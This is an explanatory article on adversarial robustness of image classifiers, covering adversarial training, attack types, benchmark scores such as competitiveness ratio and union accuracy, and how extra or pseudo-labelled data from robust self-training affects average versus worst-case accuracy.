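# Extra training data and adversarial robustness: average gains and worst-case losses across attacks

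## Robust training, attack types and extra data

Adversarial robustness is a trained model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone has deliberately altered its inputs. Researchers usually make image classifiers robust by training them on altered images, and often improve robustness further by adding training images. Retraining a robust classifier on a larger set of images can raise its average accuracy across many kinds of alteration while lowering its accuracy against one of them.

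Average accuracy across nine attacks still rises if accuracy improves by 3 percentage points against eight of them and falls by 12 against the ninth. It is harder to explain why extra data would reduce accuracy against any attack. The explanation depends on what robust training optimises and on how little some kinds of alteration have in common.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, although a person would still give it the original label. For a classifier g and an image x with label y, the attacker looks for an image x′ close to x such that g(x′) ≠ y. What counts as close depends on the attack type and strength. The type is a family of allowed changes, such as small pixel changes or spatial shifts, and the strength, written ε, limits the size of a change within that family.

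Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers. A typical attack may raise or lower each number by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Papers that rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 write this limit as 8/255 or 0.031.

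Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack of a stated strength, and it depends on what the attacker knows. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier and its training data. Such an attacker can compute exactly how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker lacks that access. One black-box method is to build adversarial examples against a different network and hope that they transfer to the target.

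A network's accuracy can differ widely between attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 87.3%. A seven-step white-box attack at ε = 8 reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. When they ran the same attack on a separately trained copy and transferred the images, the network's accuracy was 64.2%. A twenty-step white-box attack reduced it to 45.8%. Measured robust accuracy is therefore best read as an upper limit, since a longer or better attack may find failures that the first one missed.

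### Training against an attack

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\, L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Bigr]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, E for the average over images x and their labels y, L for the loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) and S for the set of allowed changes. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the allowed change δ that raises the loss most for a given image and weights. In the outer minimisation, the trainer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average.

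Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice a procedure called projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. One step, for a limit on the change to each pixel value, is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Each step of the attack computes, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, then moves the value by a small amount α in that direction. If the resulting image is outside the allowed set, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest allowed image. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point near the original image and took seven steps of size 2 within a limit of 8. The training algorithm then updates the weights on the altered image, with its original label, as if it were an ordinary example.

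Danskin's theorem partly justifies this shortcut. It shows that, under smoothness conditions, the gradient at the worst-case image can be used to reduce the worst-case loss. Real networks violate those conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on their observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

The objective covers only changes in S. If S contains only small pixel changes, the model is trained to resist those, and any resistance to rotated or recoloured images is a by-product. The attack used to alter the training images is called the training attack, and an attack used only in testing is called an unseen attack.

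### TRADES

A widely used alternative separates two kinds of mistake that the objective above combines. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into the natural error, which counts images that the model misclassifies without any perturbation, and the boundary error, which counts images that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary.

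Reducing natural error can greatly increase robust error. In one toy example, inputs are points on a line and the correct label flips every ε. A classifier that follows the labels perfectly has no natural error, but an attacker can push every point across a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because no attack can change its answer.

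Their method, TRADES, minimises the average over training images of

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(f(x), f(x'))$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image, and lowering it improves clean accuracy. The second term measures the difference between the model's predictions on the original image x and the altered version x′. Lowering it makes predictions change less around each image, which moves the decision boundary away from the data. This difference and its gradient are both zero when x′ equals x, so the search for x′ has to start from a slightly randomised copy of x.

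The weight 1/λ controls the trade-off between robust and clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 for a small CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. Later papers usually write the weight as β and compute the second term with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) gives the loss in this form.

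### What each attack changes

The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks all add a separate number to every pixel value, and they differ only in how they measure the size of the change. The ℓ∞ size is the largest absolute change to any value, the ℓ2 size is the square root of the sum of squares, and the ℓ1 size is the sum of absolute values. Limits on these sizes allow quite different sets of images. Two common limits for training on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ limit but gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 limit but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

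Spatial attacks move pixels rather than changing their colours directly. Xiao and colleagues point out that shifting a photograph by one pixel produces a large ℓ2 distance even though the result looks the same to a person. Their attack, StAdv, gives each pixel of the new image a small displacement vector that points to where in the original it gets its colour. If that point falls between pixels, the attack blends the four nearest. The attacker searches for displacements that cause an error, and penalises differences between neighbouring displacements so that the picture bends smoothly.

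The elastic attack is a variant from *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019). The attacker chooses a field of displacements under a hard limit, and a Gaussian blur smooths the field before it warps the image.

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduced ReColor under the name ReColorAdv. The attack applies one colour function to the whole image, so pixels of the same colour all change in the same way. For example, it can turn every red pixel light red. This largely preserves edges and shading, so the attack can make bigger changes than a pixel-by-pixel attack before anyone notices. The attacker sets the function on a grid of colours and interpolates between the grid points. A constraint limits how far any colour can move, and a penalty keeps similar colours moving together. Laidlaw and Feizi tried the attack in red-green-blue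 coordinates, which left visible green artefacts in one of their examples, and in CIELUV, a colour space whose distances roughly match perceived differences.

Another attack from Kang and colleagues targets the coefficients that JPEG compression uses to represent coarser and finer patterns in small patches of an image. The attacker perturbs these coefficients with projected gradient descent, then rounds them and converts them back into pixels. Changing one coefficient adds a faint pattern across a whole patch.

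The last type replaces these hand-made limits with an estimate of what people see. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, the 2018 paper behind the distance called LPIPS, compared the internal features of neural networks with human judgements of image similarity and found that they matched those judgements much better than older formulas did. To compute the distance, one passes both images through a network, normalises the activations at every layer, strings them together into one long vector φ for each image, and measures

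$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) introduced two attacks based on this distance. Perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD) alternates steps and projections as PGD does, but it approximates both operations because a network defines the boundary of the allowed set. The Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) replaces the projection with a penalty subtracted from the attacker's objective. The penalty is zero when the image is within the LPIPS limit and grows in proportion to any excess.

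The same paper proposes perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which uses a faster version of LPA as the training attack. The reasoning is that most small pixel changes, shifts and recolourings are also small perceptual changes, so a model that resists the perceptual attack should also resist many attacks not used in training. PAT does not cover conspicuous changes, such as a printed patch stuck onto an object.

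*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) gathered these attacks into a benchmark for CIFAR-10 classifiers, with separate ℓ1 and ℓ∞ versions of the JPEG attack and twenty strengths for each type. For LPIPS, a model gets credit for an image only if it withstands both PPGD and LPA.

| Attack type | What ε limits | Top of the ε range in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Sum of absolute pixel changes | 30 |
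| ℓ2 | Root of the summed squared pixel changes | 2.5 |
| ℓ∞ | Largest change to any pixel value | 0.1 |
| StAdv | Displacement of pixels | 0.1 |
| Elastic | Displacement before smoothing | 1 |
| ReColor | Movement of any colour | 0.1 |
| ℓ1 JPEG | Sum of absolute coefficient changes | 20 |
| ℓ∞ JPEG | Largest change to any coefficient | 0.2 |
| LPIPS | Perceptual distance | 0.5 |

The numbers in the last column have no common unit. An ε of 0.1 is a tenth of the brightness range for ℓ∞ but a distance across the image for StAdv, so comparing ε values does not show which attack type is harder. The range of ε values chosen for each type also affects how hard it looks. Even over the same attacks, which model looks better can depend on the score used.

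### Three kinds of extra data

Extra data means training images beyond the original set, which has 50,000 images for CIFAR-10. Labelled extra images are the simplest case. A person has assigned each one to a class, so it can be used directly in either of the losses above, but this labelling makes them the most expensive kind.

Unlabelled images are cheaper, and Zhang and colleagues note that they can help to estimate the second TRADES term, which compares two predictions and doesn't use the label. The first term does need a label. A common solution is to use a pseudo-label, which an already trained model assigns to an unlabelled image. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a version in which a model trained without attacks labels the extra images. The robust model then trains on both sets, with a weight that controls how much the extra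 set counts. If the labelling model mislabels an image, the robust model trains on the wrong label as if it were correct.

Generated data consists of images sampled from a generative model, usually one fitted to the original training set. Dai and colleagues use one million images from a denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), which starts with random noise and removes it in small steps to produce an image. That is twenty times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. Generated images also need labels, which come either from specifying the class when generating the image or from a pseudo-labelling model.

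Extra images of all three kinds normally go through the same training attack as the original ones. A larger dataset gives a better estimate of the average in the training objective but leaves the set of allowed changes, S, the same. The new images therefore directly affect robustness to the training attack, but affect robustness to unseen attacks only indirectly.

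## Choosing the attacks and the score

Suppose someone trains a robust classifier twice, once on the original images and once with extra data, and tests both models against four attacks. An attack here means one attack type at one strength. The figures below are hypothetical. The reference row gives the accuracy of a separate model trained on the attack in each column, and the last two rows give each model's accuracy as a percentage of that reference.

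| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before extra data (%) | 48 | 58 | 40 | 12 | 39.5 | 12 |
| Accuracy after extra data (%) | 56 | 66 | 42 | 8 | 43 | 8 |
| Reference accuracy (%) | 50 | 60 | 60 | 40 | | |
| Ratio before | 96 | 96.7 | 66.7 | 30 | 72.3 | 30 |
| Ratio after | 112 | 110 | 70 | 20 | 78 | 20 |

The mean accuracy rises from 39.5% to 43%, but the lowest accuracy falls from 12% to 8%. Whether to keep the extra data therefore depends on which score matters more, and that depends mostly on what the attacker can do.

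### Averages and minimums

Write $A_a$ for a model's robust accuracy under attack a, and K for the set of attacks in the test. The two simplest scores are

$$\text{average robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{a\in K}A_a,\qquad \text{worst-attack accuracy}=\min_{a\in K}A_a$$

The average is the accuracy to expect against an attacker who picks an attack from the set at random. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (Carlini, 2019) applies this reading to DEEPSEC, a testing platform that compared defences by their mean accuracy over many attacks. A DEEPSEC score of 60% meant that an attacker who chose an ℓ∞ attack 50% of the time, an ℓ2 attack 45% of the time and an ℓ0 attack (which limits how many values change) 5% of the time would fail in 60% of attempts, but no real attacker would choose attacks that way. DEEPSEC's average also ranked a defence called NAT first on CIFAR-10, although under earlier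 attacks it had been less accurate than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues for every measure of perturbation size. Averaging was probably not the only cause, since DEEPSEC built its attacks against undefended models and replayed them on the defended ones.

Random choice describes some situations. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, averages accuracy over types and severities of common image corruption, because nobody chooses the corruption to cause an error. Someone who knows how often each attack occurs can use those frequencies instead of equal weights, which the definitions of Dai and colleagues allow.

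Worst-attack accuracy assumes an attacker who knows which attack works best against the model and uses it on every image. In the example, this attacker would choose attack 4, so training on the extra data would raise the model's error rate from 88% to 92%, regardless of the gains on the other three attacks.

### Union accuracy

A stronger attacker tries every attack on each image and needs only one of them to work. Let $c_{a,i}$ be 1 if the model classifies image i correctly under attack a, and 0 if it does not. For n test images,

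$$\text{union accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a\in K}c_{a,i}$$

Worst-attack accuracy is the model's accuracy under the attack that lowers it most. Union accuracy is the share of images the model classifies correctly under every attack, so it can never be higher than worst-attack accuracy.

Average accuracy across attacks and union accuracy, the share of images the model classifies correctly under every attack, can move in opposite directions. For example, a model might be tested on ten images with two attacks. Before extra data, both attacks fool the model on images 1 to 4, so accuracy on each attack is 60%, and so is union accuracy. After extra data, one attack fools the model on images 1 to 3 and the other on images 4 to 6. Accuracy on each attack rises to 70%, so average and worst-attack accuracy both improve. But an attacker who can try both attacks now succeeds on six images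 instead of four, so union accuracy falls to 40%.

A table of accuracies under each attack is not enough to calculate union accuracy. If a model has 70% accuracy under each of two attacks, its union accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how much the failures overlap. In the four-attack example, union accuracy is at most 12% before and at most 8% after, but it could still have risen, for instance from 2% to 8%. Calculating it requires knowing which images each attack succeeded on. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend this per-image comparison for that reason in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

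Within a single attack type, failures from different search procedures should be pooled. Two procedures for ℓ∞ changes at the same ε search the same set of allowed images, and an image should count toward robust accuracy only if no allowed change causes an error. AutoAttack, the standard test that Croce and colleagues use, therefore runs four procedures in turn, each only on the images for which the earlier ones found no error. If the tester averaged over the procedures instead, adding a weak one would make the model look more robust.

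Pooling across attack types, as union accuracy does, suits an attacker who can switch freely between recolouring, warping and pixel changes, and who can tell when one has worked. Dai and colleagues point out that one very hard attack can bias the score. If even the best model can only guess against it, every model's union accuracy on CIFAR-10 will be below 10%, whatever its accuracy on the other attacks.

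### Scores relative to a reference model

An accuracy of 12% may be poor, or it may be close to the best that anyone can achieve against a severe attack. The competitiveness ratio (CR) of Dai and colleagues divides each accuracy by a reference accuracy $A^*_a$ for the same attack:

$$\text{mean CR}=\frac{100}{|K|}\sum_{a\in K}\frac{A_a}{A^*_a},\qquad \text{minimum CR}=100\times\min_{a\in K}\frac{A_a}{A^*_a}$$

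In theory, the reference is the best accuracy any model of the permitted kind could reach. Nobody knows that number, so Dai and colleagues approximate it with the average accuracy of three ResNet-18 models (fairly small, standard image networks) trained directly on the attack.

In the four-attack example, mean CR rises from 72.3 to 78 and minimum CR falls from 30 to 20, so the mean and minimum still move in opposite directions after dividing by the reference. The reference does show that attack 4 is a real weakness, since a model trained for it reaches 40%.

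The approximation affects how extra data is scored. Ratios measured against the true best accuracy could not exceed 100, but a model can beat a small reference network. In the example, the ratios on attacks 1 and 2 rise to 112 and 110, which helps offset the shortfall on attack 4. If every ratio were capped at 100, the extra data would barely change mean CR, raising it from 72.3 to 72.5. The capped figure is arguably better for someone who mainly wants to know how far a model still falls short of dedicated training.

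Mean CR measures how much robustness a model has, on average across attacks, relative to what dedicated training could achieve. Minimum CR measures this for the attack with the largest relative shortfall. Both are more useful for judging progress in training methods than for estimating how often an attack on a deployed system would succeed.

An older score from Kang and colleagues uses the reference differently. For one attack type T at six strengths, the Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness (UAR) is

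$$\text{UAR}(T)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}A_{T,\varepsilon_k}}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}A^*_{T,\varepsilon_k}}$$

mUAR is the mean score over attack types. The reference accuracy is the best that a fixed network achieves after adversarial training with the attack type being tested. The training strength can differ from the test strength, because this sometimes gives a better model.

UAR divides the sum of a model's accuracies by the sum of the reference accuracies, whereas mean CR averages the separate ratios. The difference is large when a reference accuracy is close to zero. On a 100-class image dataset, Kang and colleagues' reference accuracies for their JPEG attack are 85.0, 83.2, 79.3, 72.8, 34.8 and 1.1%, the last of which is about what random guessing would give. Suppose a model's accuracy at that strongest setting rises from 0.5% to 1.0% and nothing else changes. Mean CR over the six settings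 rises by 7.6 points and UAR by 0.14. Mean CR exaggerates noise at the hardest settings, while UAR has the opposite bias, since a large relative loss at a hard setting hardly affects it.

Dai and colleagues object that mUAR can still be biased by the difficulty of each attack type, because it weights the types equally. This objection seems weak, because UAR already divides each type by its own reference. They also define a CR variant that divides the average accuracy by the average reference, which is the same as UAR for a single attack type with equal weights. Another variant divides the lowest accuracy by the lowest reference, but those two numbers may come from different attacks. On their leaderboard, this second variant reversed the order of the three models ranked highest by minimum CR, so the choice of normalisation can change the ranking even among worst-case scores.

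### The stability constant

Dai and colleagues' other score addresses a defender who has slightly misjudged the attack. A model trained against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.50 should not do much worse at 0.51. They define the difficulty $s_a$ of an attack as the error rate of the reference model trained on it, and look for the sharpest change in accuracy between two attacks of similar difficulty:

$$L_\alpha=\max_{\substack{a\in K_{\text{train}},\,b\in K\\ 0<|s_a-s_b|\le\alpha}}\frac{|A_a-A_b|}{|s_a-s_b|}$$

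The set $K_{\text{train}}$ contains unaltered images and the training attack at strengths up to the one used in training. The limit α is 3 percentage points. A lower constant is better.

The constant depends on a single pair of attacks, and it can be very large when the two are almost equally difficult. A 20-point gap in accuracy between attacks that differ by 0.01 points in difficulty gives a constant of 2,000. Some models on the leaderboard have values in the thousands. The constant also depends on the training attack, which determines which pairs are compared. On the MultiRobustBench website, Dai and colleagues advise using the constant only to compare models with the same training attack.

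Even that comparison needs care with extra data. If extra data raises accuracy on the training attack by 5 points but doesn't change the lower accuracy on a similar unseen attack, the gap widens and the constant can get worse, although the model hasn't become less accurate on either attack. If accuracy on the training attack falls instead, the constant can improve. The constant measures how uneven the accuracies are, so it can only be interpreted alongside them.

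### The composition of the attack set

In the four-attack example, attacks 1 and 2 each gain 8 points, attack 3 gains 2 and attack 4 loses 4. Suppose that attacks 1 and 2 are small pixel attacks whose accuracies always move together. For the same two models, the gain in the mean shrinks from 3.5 points to 2 if the tester keeps only one of these attacks, and grows to 5.4 if the tester adds three more like them. Adding four near-copies of attack 4 instead turns the gain into a loss of 0.25 points.

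Many published attacks are near-copies of others. Carlini and colleagues give the example of the Basic Iterative Method, which differs from PGD mainly in lacking a random starting point. They advise testers to add a different kind of attack rather than a near-copy.

MultiRobustBench has a broad set of attacks, but its weights still favour some kinds of change. Mean CR covers nine attack types at twenty strengths each, plus the unaltered images, and weights all 181 settings equally. The three pixel attacks and two JPEG attacks account for 100 of these settings (55%), the two spatial attacks for 22% and the colour attack for 11%. Any effect of extra data on robustness to pixel and JPEG attacks will therefore dominate the mean. The weights follow from which attacks were available and practical to run, and there is no reason to think they match how often anyone would use each attack.

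Adding exact copies of an attack does not change the minimum or the union accuracy, but leaving an attack out can. If the tester leaves attack 4 out of the example, the extra data raises accuracy on every remaining attack and worst-attack accuracy from 40% to 42%, so it seems to do no harm.

The choice of attack strengths has similar effects. Kang and colleagues used their elastic attack to test a model trained against ℓ2 changes. The model seemed to resist the attack well at small strengths, but its accuracy collapsed at large ones. They warn that testing too many or too few strengths in one part of the range can make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is.

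They choose attack strengths to reduce this problem. For each attack type, the range starts at the largest ε that adversarial training can withstand with almost no loss of accuracy. It ends at the smallest ε that either pushes an adversarially trained model's accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people. They repeatedly double ε between these ends and keep the six values whose reference accuracies best match those of the ℓ∞ attack. This makes the settings roughly similar in difficulty across attack types. Dai and colleagues instead use twenty evenly spaced values, which are easier to read on a graph but may include many more hard settings for one type than for another.

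### Minimums close to zero

A larger ε permits every change that a smaller one permits, so a model's true robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows. For any attack type, the lowest accuracy is therefore always at the strongest setting tested. The minimum CR is usually there too, because each reference model is trained for its own setting while the model under test stays the same. It can occur at a weaker setting, since the reference accuracy also falls as ε grows. The choice of the largest ε therefore largely determines the worst-case score.

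It is easy to set the maximum attack strength too high. Carlini criticised DEEPSEC for using ℓ∞ strengths of 0.1 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, about three and six times the usual limit. At a strength of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image solid grey, and no classifier could recover the label. The ℓ∞ range in MultiRobustBench also ends at 0.1, so part of its worst-case score may depend on perturbations that some researchers would exclude as too large.

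The highest minimum CR that Dai and colleagues report for the 16 models on their leaderboard is 3.30. A classifier that answers "cat" for every image would have a minimum CR of at least 10, because a tenth of CIFAR-10 test images show cats, so its accuracy is 10% under any attack, and no reference accuracy can exceed 100%. The trained models' low scores are a fair warning about the worst case, but because they all fall below the score of a useless classifier, the differences among them carry very little information.

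Small differences near zero are also hard to separate from noise. If the reference accuracy is 40% and there are 10,000 test images, a fall in minimum CR from 3 to 2 corresponds to 40 images. Results can vary much more than that between runs. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's version of a simple one-step attack 16 times, its success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points.

A floor can also hide a loss completely. If accuracy under an attack is already 0% without the extra data, it cannot fall further, even if much weaker versions of the attack succeed once the data is added. Finding out whether extra data has made an attack more effective requires comparing the models at attack strengths where both still classify a fair share of images correctly.

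### Accuracy curves

The simplest way to do this is to plot robust accuracy against ε for each attack type, with one curve for the model trained with extra data and one for the model trained without it. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) proposed such curves because accuracy at a few chosen strengths may not reflect a model's overall behaviour. Dai and colleagues provide them on their website because readers can't tell from CR or the stability constant whether a model consistently fails on one attack type.

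Computing the curves need not take much more work than computing a single score. For each image, the tester searches for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds. The accuracy at any given ε is then the share of images whose smallest successful ε is larger. Dai and colleagues use a binary search over their twenty values, which takes about five attacks per image instead of twenty.

Two models can swap ranks as the attack strength ε changes. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tested published defences at values of ε other than those RobustBench uses. Under ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. Extra data could similarly raise accuracy against weak attacks of one type and lower it against strong attacks of the same type. A test at a single ε would find only one of these effects.

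Curves also help expose faulty attacks. Carlini noticed that one of DEEPSEC's attacks on handwritten digits succeeded less often with a limit of 0.6 than with 0.2. An attacker with more freedom should never do worse, so the attack must have been failing. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending every curve until the attack succeeds on all images. Very large strengths are therefore useful for checking that an attack works, even if they make a poor basis for a score.

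*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) cautions that the area under each curve does not allow a fair comparison between models with different clean accuracies, because the area depends on clean accuracy. That is a particular problem here, because extra data often raises clean accuracy and would enlarge the area near ε = 0 even if the model had become no harder to attack. Scionis and colleagues propose a Defense Optimality Index, which measures the gap between a model's curve and the best accuracy that any model in a comparison set reaches at each ε. This removes the need to pick one ε, but the result depends on the comparison set, and their tests cover only ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes. A gain at small ε can also cancel a loss at large ε.

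## Getting extra data and training on it

Adversarial training can make a network robust on its training images without making it equally robust on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide residual network, a common design for image recognition, on CIFAR-10 images perturbed by an ℓ∞ attack. The trained network classified nearly all the training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of the test images. Its accuracy on unperturbed test images was about 87%. Since the network had enough capacity to resist the attack on the 50,000 training images, a natural explanation is that there were too few of them for this robustness to generalize.

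### Why robustness can need more data

Schmidt and colleagues studied this idea in a toy problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is a list of d numbers. An unknown vector θ* is the average input of class +1, and −θ* is the average input of class −1. Every example is its class average plus independent noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate:

$$x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\theta^*,\sigma^2 I),\qquad \|\theta^*\|_2=\sqrt{d}$$

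The length √d means that a typical coordinate of θ* is about 1 in size. To estimate θ* from n labelled examples, the learner flips the sign of those from class −1 and averages them all:

$$\hat w=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i x_i$$

The classifier then predicts the sign of the score ŵ·x. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift every coordinate by ε in the direction that hurts, which lowers the score of the correct class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, give the resulting error rates for any weights w:

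$$\text{clean error}=Q\!\left(\frac{\theta^*\!\cdot w}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right),\qquad \text{robust error}=Q\!\left(\frac{\theta^*\!\cdot w-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. As an example, take a million coordinates, each entry of θ* equal to 1 or −1, noise of σ = 20 and an attack strength of ε = 0.25. The formulas then give roughly these accuracies:

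| Labelled examples | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 100.0 | 32.0 |
| 20 | 100.0 | 82.5 |
| 26 | 100.0 | 99.1 |

With one example, each weight is a signal of size 1 plus noise of size 20. On unaltered inputs, the noise mostly cancels over a million coordinates. The correct class gets an average score of about 1 million, with a standard deviation of 0.4 million, so the score rarely has the wrong sign. But the attacker's shifts all lower the score, and together they can subtract 4 million. With 26 examples, averaging reduces the noise in each weight to about 4. The attacker can then subtract only 0.8 million, and the standard deviation falls to 0.08 million, so the correct class nearly always keeps a positive score.

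Schmidt and colleagues prove that this pattern holds more generally. If σ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$, one labelled example is enough, with high probability, for a clean error of at most 1%. For attack strengths $\varepsilon$ between $d^{-1/4}/4$ and 1/4, a robust error of at most 1% requires a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples. For a fixed $\varepsilon$, multiplying the number of coordinates $d$ by 100 therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by about ten.

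A better algorithm would still need most of this extra data. If σ is a fixed multiple of $d^{1/4}$ and the entries of θ* are drawn from a normal distribution, then any learning algorithm with at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ labelled examples has an expected robust error of at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$. Always answering +1 gives an error of one half, so training on so few examples barely helps against the attack.

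The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. In a second toy problem, every coordinate is +1 or −1, much as most pixels in the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset are nearly black or nearly white. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 needs no more, because rounding undoes any small change. Consistent with this, adversarial training on MNIST reached about 90% robust accuracy with little gap between training and test images. Photographs have no equally simple rounding step, so they are plausibly closer to the Gaussian case, though neither toy problem can show how many photographs would be enough.

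### Unlabelled data in the Gaussian model

Carmon and colleagues asked whether the additional examples need labels. They set the noise to $\sigma=(n_0 d)^{1/4}$, so that $n_0$ labelled examples give a clean error of at most one third. They then proved that $n_0$ labelled examples give an expected robust error of at most 0.1% if the learner also has

$$\tilde n\;\ge\;288\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}\;\cdot n_0$$

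unlabelled ones. The theorem requires ε to be below one half and $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ to exceed a certain constant. When all the examples have labels, the same bound holds with 4 in place of 288. The proofs therefore allow for up to 72 times as many inputs, but the number of labels does not have to grow with the dimension.

The theorem uses self-training. The learner estimates ŵ from the labelled examples, uses it to assign pseudo-labels to the rest, and then averages the pseudo-labelled inputs as if the labels were correct. If a share e of the pseudo-labels is wrong, the average is (1 − 2e)θ* plus noise, and more unlabelled inputs reduce the noise. With a third of the pseudo-labels wrong, the average without noise is a third as long as θ* but has the same direction, and the sign of the score depends only on direction. In the numerical example, a classifier trained on one labelled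 example assigns pseudo-labels that are 99.4% correct, so about 27 unlabelled examples would replace the 26 labelled ones.

Irrelevant inputs increase the amount of unlabelled data needed. If only a share α of the unlabelled inputs belongs to either class and the rest is pure noise, the required total grows in proportion to 1/α². If half of the inputs are irrelevant, the learner needs four times as many.

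This theory gives a good reason to expect gains on the attack it analyses, but it is less informative about other attacks. In its model, a better estimate of θ* also helps against ℓ2 changes, so there is no trade-off between attacks, although there is in other theoretical models.

### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues turned the idea into robust self-training, a procedure for training neural networks. They applied it to CIFAR-10 in four steps.

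1. **Train a labeller.** They trained a network on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images in the ordinary way, without attacks. It reached a clean accuracy of 96.0%. The labeller doesn't need to be robust, because it only has to label unaltered images.
2. **Select images.** The source was 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of search-engine results from which CIFAR-10 itself was drawn. Most of its pictures show none of the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier with an eleventh class for "not CIFAR-10". They removed near-duplicates of the test images and kept the 50,000 most confident matches for each class, 500,000 images in all.
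3. **Assign pseudo-labels.** The labeller from step 1 gave each selected image a class.
4. **Train robustly on the mixture.** They trained a new network with the TRADES loss at an ℓ∞ strength of 8/255.

The last step minimises the robust loss over both sets, with a weight w on the pseudo-labelled one:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_{\text{robust}}(\theta,x_i,y_i)+w\sum_{i=1}^{\tilde n}L_{\text{robust}}(\theta,\tilde x_i,\tilde y_i)$$

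They set w by filling each batch with 128 original and 128 pseudo-labelled images. There were ten times as many extra images as original ones, so this corresponds to w = 0.1. Over the 39,000 training steps, the network went through the original images about 100 times and the extra ones about ten times.

Carmon and colleagues estimate that 90–95% of the selected images were relevant, but many of the images selected as frogs or deer showed something else. They left the errors in, partly because unlabelled data in other applications would have similar ones.

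Carmon and colleagues tuned an ℓ∞ attack specifically to defeat their own model and used it on the others as well. It lowered accuracy further than the usual 20-step attacks did:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, original images only | 84.9 | 55.4 |
| Robust self-training, 500,000 extra images | 89.7 | 62.5 |
| Ordinary self-training, same extra images | 96.4 | 0 |

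Extra data improved robust accuracy by 7.1 points and clean accuracy by 4.8 points when combined with adversarial training, but gave no robustness without it. Robust accuracy also improved at every other ℓ∞ strength tested.

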